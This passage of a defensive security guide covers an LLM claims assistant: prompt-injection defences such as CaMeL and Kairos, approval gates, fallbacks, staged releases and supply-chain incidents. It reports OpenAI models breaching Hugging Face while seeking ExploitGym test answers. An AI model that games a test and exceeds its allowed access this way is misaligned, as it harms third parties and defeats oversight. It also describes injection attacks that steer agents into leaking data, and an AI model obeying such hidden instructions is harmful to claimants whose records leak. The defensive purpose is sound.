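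Precise tasks also make an undefended model harder to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the user had named the action but left details to a document, and 87.5% when the document determined the action. An integrator that can't use CaMeL can at least replace "deal with this letter" with "extract the total and draft an acknowledgement".

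Other researchers have tried to reduce CaMeL's drawbacks. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before running it. If the plan lacks a required approval step, it fails the check, and the planning model gets a description of the fault so it can repair the plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a programming language's type system to control where data may go. Its agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without being split in two, and blocked all but one injection, which was in a travel task.

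### What CaMeL doesn't protect

CaMeL doesn't make the reading model accurate. A hostile estimate can still cause it to report €24,800 instead of €2,480, and the program will pass the false total to whichever step the plan specifies. The output checks and payment limits have to catch the error.

An attacker can also choose between actions that the plan already contains. Suppose the plan sends injury claims to a senior handler and pays small repair claims automatically. An attacker can then choose which happens by writing a letter that hides or invents an injury. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and the plan often included closing a cookie notice. The agent clicked on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, and versions of the attack got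 past both of the team's additional defences.

Connecting several protected agents can reintroduce the vulnerability that the protection was meant to remove. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database of job applicants and another sent messages. A coordinating agent put the database text into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and e-mailed the applicants' details to an attacker. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it on each agent separately. When the team passed instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell slightly further. An integrator that splits the claims assistant into several agents needs the same separation.

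CaMeL's implementation also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a small formal language, that changing untrusted data can't affect any value labelled as trusted. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the same researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence of untrusted data when a program sets a value inside an "if" statement that depends on a letter. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL's developers acknowledge some side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing, that can reveal private data. Bad rules are a more ordinary risk. CaMeL will let any address on the claim receive any document if the integrator's e-mail rule allows it.

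### Human approval without fatigue

Some useful actions could do too much harm to be automated. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. For the claims assistant, it might block changes to a claimant's bank details, allow saving drafts and sending standard acknowledgements, and require a person to approve sending medical documents outside the company or making payments above the limit.

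Approving every e-mail is as impractical as checking every document. If the assistant drafts 20,000 e-mails a day, approving them at 20 seconds each would take about 14 people, who would soon stop reading. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made the effect clear (some had both problems). The reports come from people who ran into trouble, so they don't show how often approval works.

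*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests increase. Sending more actions for review improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. This result comes from modeling, not tests on people, so the integrator has to find the limit for its own reviewers. To do this, it can add a few obviously wrong but harmless drafts to the queue each week and count how many the reviewers approve.

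Other limits on a model can reduce the number of actions a person must approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in an isolated environment cut approval prompts in its coding tool by 84%. If only 2% of the claims assistant's e-mails, or 400 a day, need approval, a reviewer can spend a minute on each and finish in under seven hours.

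The prompt should state plainly who will receive which documents, where the address came from, and whether anyone can reverse the action. It should also show earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action that looks harmless can finish something the user has forbidden. For example, the assistant might copy a medical letter into a shared folder and later send the repair firm a link to that folder. A reviewer who saw only the second request would have little reason to refuse it.

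An agent can keep working while an action waits for a person's approval. Kairos, a system that Hempel and colleagues developed, holds a doubtful action and gives the agent a stand-in result so it can continue. Kairos decides whether to allow the action just before it would become irreversible, when later steps may have shown what it was for. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as with no defence, compared with only 42.7% under a strict version that refused every doubtful action. The holding mechanism added about two milliseconds per file operation or network request.

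In those tests, another language model made the decisions, and attacks could fool it too. Attacks rewritten to defeat Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time, mostly when the user had told the agent to follow a document. Holding also works badly when later steps need the real result. This is rarely a problem with the claims assistant's e-mails, so the product can hold each one that needs approval and continue with the next document.

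### Timeouts, cut-offs and fallbacks

A model that stops answering can disrupt the insurer's work as much as a hostile letter can. The integrator first has to decide how long to wait for an answer. If the hosted model answers 99% of requests within 12 seconds, the product might give up after 20, try once more after a short random pause, and use a fallback if that also fails. Retries need a strict limit because they multiply. If three programs in a chain each try three times, one failed request becomes 27 calls to a host that is already failing.

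A circuit breaker automatically stops sending work to a failing component. The assistant handles about 69 documents a minute. If 14 fail within a minute, the breaker could stop all requests for the next minute, then send one as a test and resume if it succeeds.

The breaker should count bad answers as well as missing ones. Suppose the output checks normally reject 2% of extracted totals, or about 10 in 500. If they reject 30 of the last 500, this is very unlikely to be chance, and the product should stop using the extraction model until someone has investigated. Security alerts need a narrower response. If three blocked e-mails switched off the e-mail tool for everyone, an attacker could shut down the service by sending three letters. The product should suspend the tool for the affected claim first, and for the whole insurer only when the attempts come from many claims.

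| Fallback | What it can do | What the integrator has to prepare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second model from another supplier | Summaries and drafts, perhaps less accurate | A contract, data terms, tested prompts and enough capacity |
| Rules | Acknowledge letters and read the insurer's own forms | Templates and a program for each form |
| Human queue | Almost everything, slowly | Trained staff and an order of priority |

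The second model needs the same restrictions as the first, because an attacker who can trigger the fallback also chooses which model reads the letter. If the guard model fails, the safer default is to process letters without the e-mail tool until it recovers. (These fallbacks cover outages. Permanently replacing a withdrawn model takes longer planning.)

Staff can't absorb a full outage. If documents arrive evenly, a four-hour failure leaves about 16,700 unprocessed. At three minutes each, handling them by hand would take 833 staff hours, and ten people could process only 800 during the outage. The queue should put documents about injuries and legal deadlines first and let ordinary invoices wait. Once service returns, a system that can process documents 25% faster than they arrive needs 16 hours to clear the backlog.

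### Working out the availability

Availability is the share of time that a service works. Suppose every document must pass through three services (the extraction model, the hosted language model and the insurer's claims system), each working 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three work at once 0.995³ of the time, or about 98.5%. If the product has two language models that fail independently and needs only one, both are down 0.005² of the time, so at least one works 99.9975% of the time.

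| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One service | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Three services, all needed | 98.5% | 131 hours |
| Two independent alternatives | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two alternatives behind one gateway that works 99.9% of the time | 99.9% | 9 hours |
| Two alternatives behind one gateway that works 99.5% of the time | 99.5% | 44 hours |

The last two rows show how easily a shared part cancels the benefit. Every request passes through the gateway, so the product can't be more reliable than the gateway. A shared cloud has the same effect, even when the models come from different companies. If 0.1 percentage points of each model's 0.5% downtime come from failures in the same data centre, both models are down at once about 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. The integrator should ask both suppliers where their services run, and check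 for other shared parts such as the login system and its own internet connection.

A second language model also protects only against failures of the first. The product still needs the extraction model and the claims system, so its availability rises only from 98.5% to 99.0%, and downtime falls from 131 hours a year to 88. If the extraction model fails as often as the hosted language model, running a second copy of the extraction model in another data centre would reduce downtime by roughly the same amount again, and may well cost less than a second supplier.

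These figures assume that the switch to the backup always works. If it fails one time in 20, perhaps because a password has expired, the pair's downtime rises from 13 minutes a year to about 2.4 hours. The integrator can find such faults by sending 1% of ordinary traffic to the backup every day and rerunning the reference test set on it. The integrator should also turn off the main model for an hour once a month, during working hours and with the insurer's agreement, to test the switch.

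## Responding to upstream changes and incidents

A fallback can keep the claims assistant running for hours or days, but some upstream changes last longer. A host may permanently withdraw a model, a supplier may get a new owner, or an intruder may break into a model repository. Any of these can make an earlier assessment wrong. NCSC New Zealand recommends ongoing assessments after the initial one and an incident response plan specifically for the AI supply chain.

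### Events that reopen an assessment

Repeating every check after every event would take weeks. The integrator should repeat only those whose results the event could have changed:

| Event | Repeat now | Usually still valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version of a hosted model | Reference test set, letters with hidden instructions, data terms for that exact version | The host's audit report |
| New version of a downloaded model | Hashes, file scans, backdoor comparisons, labelled invoices | The check on the publisher's account |
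| Retirement notice | Whether a tested successor can be live in time, and which prompts and adapters depend on the old version | Everything about the old version until it goes |
| Changed terms | Retention, subcontractors, liability, and any promise to the insurer that depends on them | Tests of the model |
| Changed ownership | Cancellation rights, location of data, who can change the weights | Tests of the model, until the new owner alters it |
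| Published vulnerability | Versions in use, and whether the product uses the flawed part | Assessments of other suppliers |
| Breach at a supplier | Hashes, passwords and tokens the supplier held, data it stored | Accuracy tests, if the hashes match |
| A government or customer bars a supplier | Which products use that supplier, directly or through a reseller | Tests of the replacement, if someone has run them recently |

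The last event can happen even if the model works perfectly. Since 2020, US law has generally barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment as an essential part of their systems, even if the equipment isn't used for the government's work. A similar rule about a model supplier could force an integrator with even one government customer to remove that supplier's models from all its products. The AI-BOM would show how many products use those models.

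Suppliers often send notices to the person who opened the account, and that person may have left the company. The integrator should give every supplier a shared email address that two named people check.

### Releasing a new version in stages

When the host offers a new version of the language model, the integrator first checks its data terms and runs the reference test set, before sending it any real letters. For the claims assistant, the rest of the release could go like this:

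1. For three days, send a copy of 1% of the documents to the new version. Claims handlers still get the old version's answers, and a program stores the new ones for comparison. The new version has no working tools, because otherwise a claimant could receive two e-mails.
2. Read 100 pairs of answers on which the versions disagree. Fix the prompt if the new version misreads it, then start again.
3. Move 5% of claims to the new version. Assign whole claims, so that one version handles every letter about the same accident.
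4. After a day, compare the results with limits written down before the trial.
5. If the results are within the limits, move to 25% of claims, then to all of them. If they aren't, return every claim to the old version.

The limits might look like this:

| Measure | Old version | Roll back if above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts that handlers correct | 8% | 10% |
| Drafts that the output checks block | 0.5% | 1% |
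| Requests that the host's filters refuse | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Replies that take more than 12 seconds | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden instructions followed, in 40 test letters | 0 | 0 |

A 5% share gives about 1,000 drafts a day, so chance would rarely push an 8% correction rate above 10%. Someone has to set the limits in advance because people who have spent six weeks on an upgrade will be tempted to argue that 11% is close enough.

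Trying a new model version on a small share of documents first limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. Suppose the product handles 100,000 documents a day, the new version gets one in 100 wrong, and staff take a day to notice. A full release would produce 1,000 bad results, while a 5% trial would produce 50. Rolling back doesn't correct those 50, so the integrator has to log which version handled each document. It can then run the trial's 5,000 documents through the old version and look for differences.

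A rollback must also restore the old version's prompts, adapters and search index, which are listed in the previous edition of the AI-BOM. The staged release mostly measures ordinary mistakes, and a backdoor would probably not activate during it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the old version, the integrator should switch that version off or restrict it at once, rather than leave it handling 95% of claims during the trial.

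### Losing access to a model

Downloaded weights stay available for a rollback, but a hosted version is available only until the host retires it. Suppose the host will retire the old language model on 1 June 2027. If the staged release takes six weeks and the integrator wants four more weeks in which it can still roll back, the release has to start by 23 March. Notice in April would leave no time for a proper trial, which is a reason to ask for six months' notice in the contract.

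Claude Fable 5 disappeared without notice. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The government was apparently concerned about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

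Buying the same model from a reseller gave no protection. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that it didn't know "if or when" access would return, and Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) warned that requests would fail while access was suspended. A notice clause couldn't have helped either, because Anthropic had to obey the order immediately. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the order as the first known time the US has used export controls in this way, so few integrators could have planned for it specifically.

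The easiest replacement was an older model the integrator had recently used. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so anyone who had moved to Fable 5 in its first three days could return to the previous model if they had kept its prompts. Another American company's newest model was a less certain choice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An integrator worried about government orders could keep a tested open-weight model on its own servers, even if it writes slightly worse drafts.

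Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name but behaved differently because Anthropic had added a stricter classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. An insurer's letters rarely contain code, but a claim under a cyber-insurance policy might describe a break-in in enough detail to be flagged. Anthropic says it sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) shows Vercel's customers how to list their own substitutes, which the gateway tries in order when Anthropic refuses a request. In either case, the product could request one model and receive an answer from another. The integrator should test every model on that list, log which one answered, and put the returning model through a staged release as if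 it were new.

An integrator can also lose access to a model after a change of ownership, including its own. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided. According to Shah and Kalia (2026), OpenAI said the contract gave it only a limited period to cancel after a change of control. An integrator preparing for a sale should check its supplier contracts for change-of-control clauses before the buyer reviews them.

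Cursor had other suppliers. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic. He had reason to play down the problem, but a product that sent 95% of its traffic to one supplier would have been in a worse position. The article also says that users could keep access by supplying their own OpenAI keys or going through a cloud gateway. For the claims assistant, asking the insurer to supply its own key would require new data terms and a new split of security duties, so it could take longer than 76 days.

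OpenAI extended access past the November deadline, then agreed on 2 December to keep its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). An integrator in the same position that had spent the autumn moving to another supplier would not have needed the move after all. It would still have been right to start, because nobody could have relied on a reversal in August, and it would have a tested backup for next time.

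### Working through a compromised package

On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call models from many hosts. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively attributes the upload to credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's build system and that attackers had already compromised. The attackers apparently used these credentials to upload the packages straight to PyPI, the public store for Python software. The source code on GitHub was clean, so customers would not have found the malicious code by reviewing the repository.

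The packages searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. LiteLLM (2026) reports in notes from a public meeting that PyPI had deleted them by 16:00.

An integrator that relied only on the litellm project's own page or only on the formal advisory could have lost a day in responding to the March 2026 attack. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how someone using the owner's account closed the public discussion on the project's page at around 13:03, while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. Schaumann sent the formal advisory, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), to a widely read security mailing list almost 28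 hours after the first malicious upload.

Now suppose that the claims assistant's gateway uses LiteLLM, and the integrator hears about the attack at 13:00.

The team first searches the SBOMs linked to its AI-BOM for LiteLLM, including copies that other packages bring in. The production gateway is pinned to version 1.82.6, as the nightly comparison confirms. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the whole gateway) was also unaffected because its makers had pinned their dependencies.

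Next come machines that the product's records don't cover, such as build servers, test machines and developers' laptops. LiteLLM's page has two volunteer scripts that search the logs of automated build jobs, and they show how easily such a search can miss something:

- They look only at jobs from the day on which someone runs them, so anyone who runs them later has to change the date.
- Their window ends at 12:44 UTC, although LiteLLM's own advice covers installations until 16:00. A company's internal package cache could have gone on supplying a bad version after PyPI removed it.
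- They count a log as clean if they can't open it, for instance because it has expired.
- Their search pattern finds "litellm-1.82.8" but not "litellm==1.82.8", which is how some installers print it.

The integrator corrects the scripts and finds one build server that installed version 1.82.8. Willison (2026) notes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the malicious code, while 1.82.7 did nothing until a program imported the infected part. A machine that had installed 1.82.7 but never used it might be safe, but replacing its passwords is probably quicker than proving that.

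The integrator disconnects the build server from the network and copies its disk for investigators before deleting anything. It then searches its traffic logs for the two web addresses that LiteLLM published. It also checks neighbouring machines, because FutureSearch found that the malware could spread through Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many servers.

The integrator then replaces every secret that the server could read, since LiteLLM advises treating all of them as stolen. A password changed while the infected machine is still connected may be stolen again, and an old key keeps working until someone cancels it, even after a new one is issued. The integrator starts with the keys that open claim files, then replaces those that can change the product, then the rest. Replacing 40 secrets at 15 minutes each takes one person ten hours, so the last key could stay usable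 until the next morning. The integrator also checks whether a stranger used each secret between 10:39 and when it stopped working.

The integrator rebuilds the server with a LiteLLM version whose hash it can check. The LiteLLM team compared 20 earlier releases with their source code and published the hashes. It followed with its first new release on 30 March.

The insurer should hear before all of this is finished. An illustrative notice:

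> On 24 March, one of our build servers installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, a version of the software package that steals passwords. The server held no claim files, but it did hold a password for our store of test documents. We disconnected the server at 13:50 UTC and cancelled the password at 14:20. We found no sign in our logs that anyone else used the password that day. The claims assistant runs version 1.82.6, which is safe. We are still checking two laptops and will write again by 18:00 tomorrow.

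The notice gives times, separates what the integrator knows from what it is still checking, and says when the next message will come. If the search had found nothing, two sentences saying so would still spare the insurer from having to ask. (Legal deadlines for reporting may already be running by this point.)

### What hashes could settle after the Hugging Face breach

When Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, integrators couldn't examine the machines involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder uploaded a dataset that made a processing server run hostile code, collected passwords there, and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, and said it had checked its published software and found it clean.

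When the company published its account on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. OpenAI's models turned out to be responsible. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym. They don't seem to have been trying to damage anything, but someone who wanted to alter models could have used the same access.

An integrator that had recorded a hash before July could check part of Hugging Face's account for itself:

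| Question | What the integrator could verify | What it had to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has our running copy of the extraction model changed? | Its hash against the old record | Nothing about the breach |
| Did someone replace the file on the hub? | The hash of a fresh download of the same commit | What the hub served to other people |
| Is a model we first downloaded after the breach genuine? | The publisher's signature, or a hash from someone who downloaded it earlier | Hugging Face's finding, if neither exists |
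| Did the intruder read our private files? | Unusual activity on its own account | Hugging Face's internal logs |
| Did the intruder take our access token? | Nothing directly, but it could replace the token | Whether anyone had copied the old one |

The integrator can check the claims assistant's model by downloading it again and comparing its hash with a record kept outside Hugging Face. At 100 megabytes a second, the 18-gigabyte download takes three minutes. If the hashes match, the integrator knows the file is the one it approved, whatever happened on the hub's servers. A match provides no evidence about backdoors beyond what the earlier tests found.

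Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes what Hugging Face's later findings show from what they leave open. These findings matter most to an integrator without an old hash. The company found that no unauthorised package had shipped, but this doesn't show that the intruder was unable to change one. It also found no bulk copying from databases in the logs it reviewed, but those logs may not cover all the data that left. The findings are reasonable ones from a company that had hired outside specialists and reported the attack to the police, but an integrator should record their date and limits and read the next update.

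Hugging Face recommended that all users replace their access tokens. Replacing a token takes minutes, so users had little reason to wait for proof that theirs had been stolen.

The investigators wanted a language model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the hosted models they tried refused because the logs contained real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face says this reduced days of work to hours and advises others to choose such a model before they need it. An integrator could face the same refusals. A ten-person company probably can't justify a server for this purpose alone, but if it already keeps an open-weight fallback for drafting letters, it can test in advance whether that model will read an attack log.

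### Why vulnerability feeds fit models poorly

LiteLLM was fairly easy to search for because its flaw had a precise machine-readable description. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists the package's standard identifier and affected versions. The remedy is to install a different version and clean up.

Many models have no identifier that everyone uses. A developer may announce a flaw in "version 2" while the integrator's copy is identified by a repository name, a commit and a hash. A converted copy of the same weights has a different hash. A hosted model may keep its name when its behaviour changes, as Fable 5 did.

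Flaws in behaviour are hard to describe as present or absent. A sentence that makes the extraction model ignore its instructions might work in 12 of 40 attempts, less often after the prompt is changed, and never on a scanned page. Often no patch exists. The integrator can tighten the guard model, remove a tool, or train the affected model further or replace it, but any of these changes may cause new errors. When a host fixes its own model, customers receive the fix without installing anything, but they can't test it first or refuse it.

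People disagree about how serious such flaws are, as Anthropic and the US government did over the Fable 5 report. Anthropic says the industry has no shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The company has proposed scoring them on four points: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration in the report, which would give that jailbreak a low score on the first point.

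That scale suits a developer worried about how its model could help someone harm the rest of the world, but it fits the claims assistant less well. A hidden instruction that makes the assistant e-mail a medical letter could score near zero for capability because it gives the attacker no new skill, yet it would be the integrator's worst incident to date. An integrator should rate a flaw by what its own tools and permissions would let an attacker do with it.

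If researchers found a backdoor in the extraction model's nine-billion-parameter base, their report would probably name only the base. The integrator would find its own derivative through the AI-BOM's lineage field, but further training might have weakened the backdoor or left it intact. The integrator would therefore have to test the model after finding a match, whereas it could go straight to cleaning a machine that had LiteLLM 1.82.8.

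Until better feeds exist, the integrator can write its own entries. Each could give the model's hash, hub identifier and base model, the exact input that causes the problem, how often that input works, and any restriction now in force. The input is the most useful part, because a colleague can rerun it on every related model and again after each upgrade. The integrator should send the same details privately to the developer, the host and the hub. In June 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but a flaw that leaks claim files may not qualify. It therefore helps to ask each supplier beforehand where to send such a report.

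### Measuring the response

The most useful single measure is the time from an advisory to a complete list of affected products and machines. A team can easily understate it by counting only the time to its first list. Suppose the LiteLLM warning arrives at 13:00, the team lists four machines by 13:40, and somebody finds an infected laptop at 10:00 the next day. The time is 21 hours, because the first list was missing one of the five machines. If the team reports 40 minutes instead, it will probably be just as slow to find the laptop next time.

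| Measure | Likely cause of a bad result |
| --- | --- |
| Advisory to the last affected machine found | Records leave out build servers, laptops or indirect dependencies |
| Finding a machine to cancelling its last secret | Nobody knows which secrets the machine could read |
| Supplier's discovery to its notice | A weak contract clause, or an address that nobody reads |
| Decision to roll back to the old version handling every claim | Missing prompts or indexes, or an old version that has already retired |
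| Share of upstream changes that the integrator's tests caught before a user complained | A reference test set that is too easy or runs too seldom |

The integrator should also record when the exposure began. In the LiteLLM attack, a team that measured its response time from the mailing-list message and cancelled every secret within two hours would have seemed to respond quickly, even though thieves could have had those secrets for nearly 30 hours.

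Serious incidents are rare, so averages aren't very useful. With one real incident and four drills a year, the worst of the five results is a better guide to what needs fixing than their mean. Managers also have to be careful about rewarding speed, because a team judged on how quickly it closes the list has an incentive to stop looking for more items to add.

The integrator can extend its quarterly AI-BOM drill to machines that may be missing from its records. Someone installs a harmless package with an unusual name on several machines, such as laptops and forgotten test servers, and issues a made-up advisory about it. The team then searches for the package without knowing how many copies there are. If it finds three of four, it works out why the fourth machine was missing from the records.
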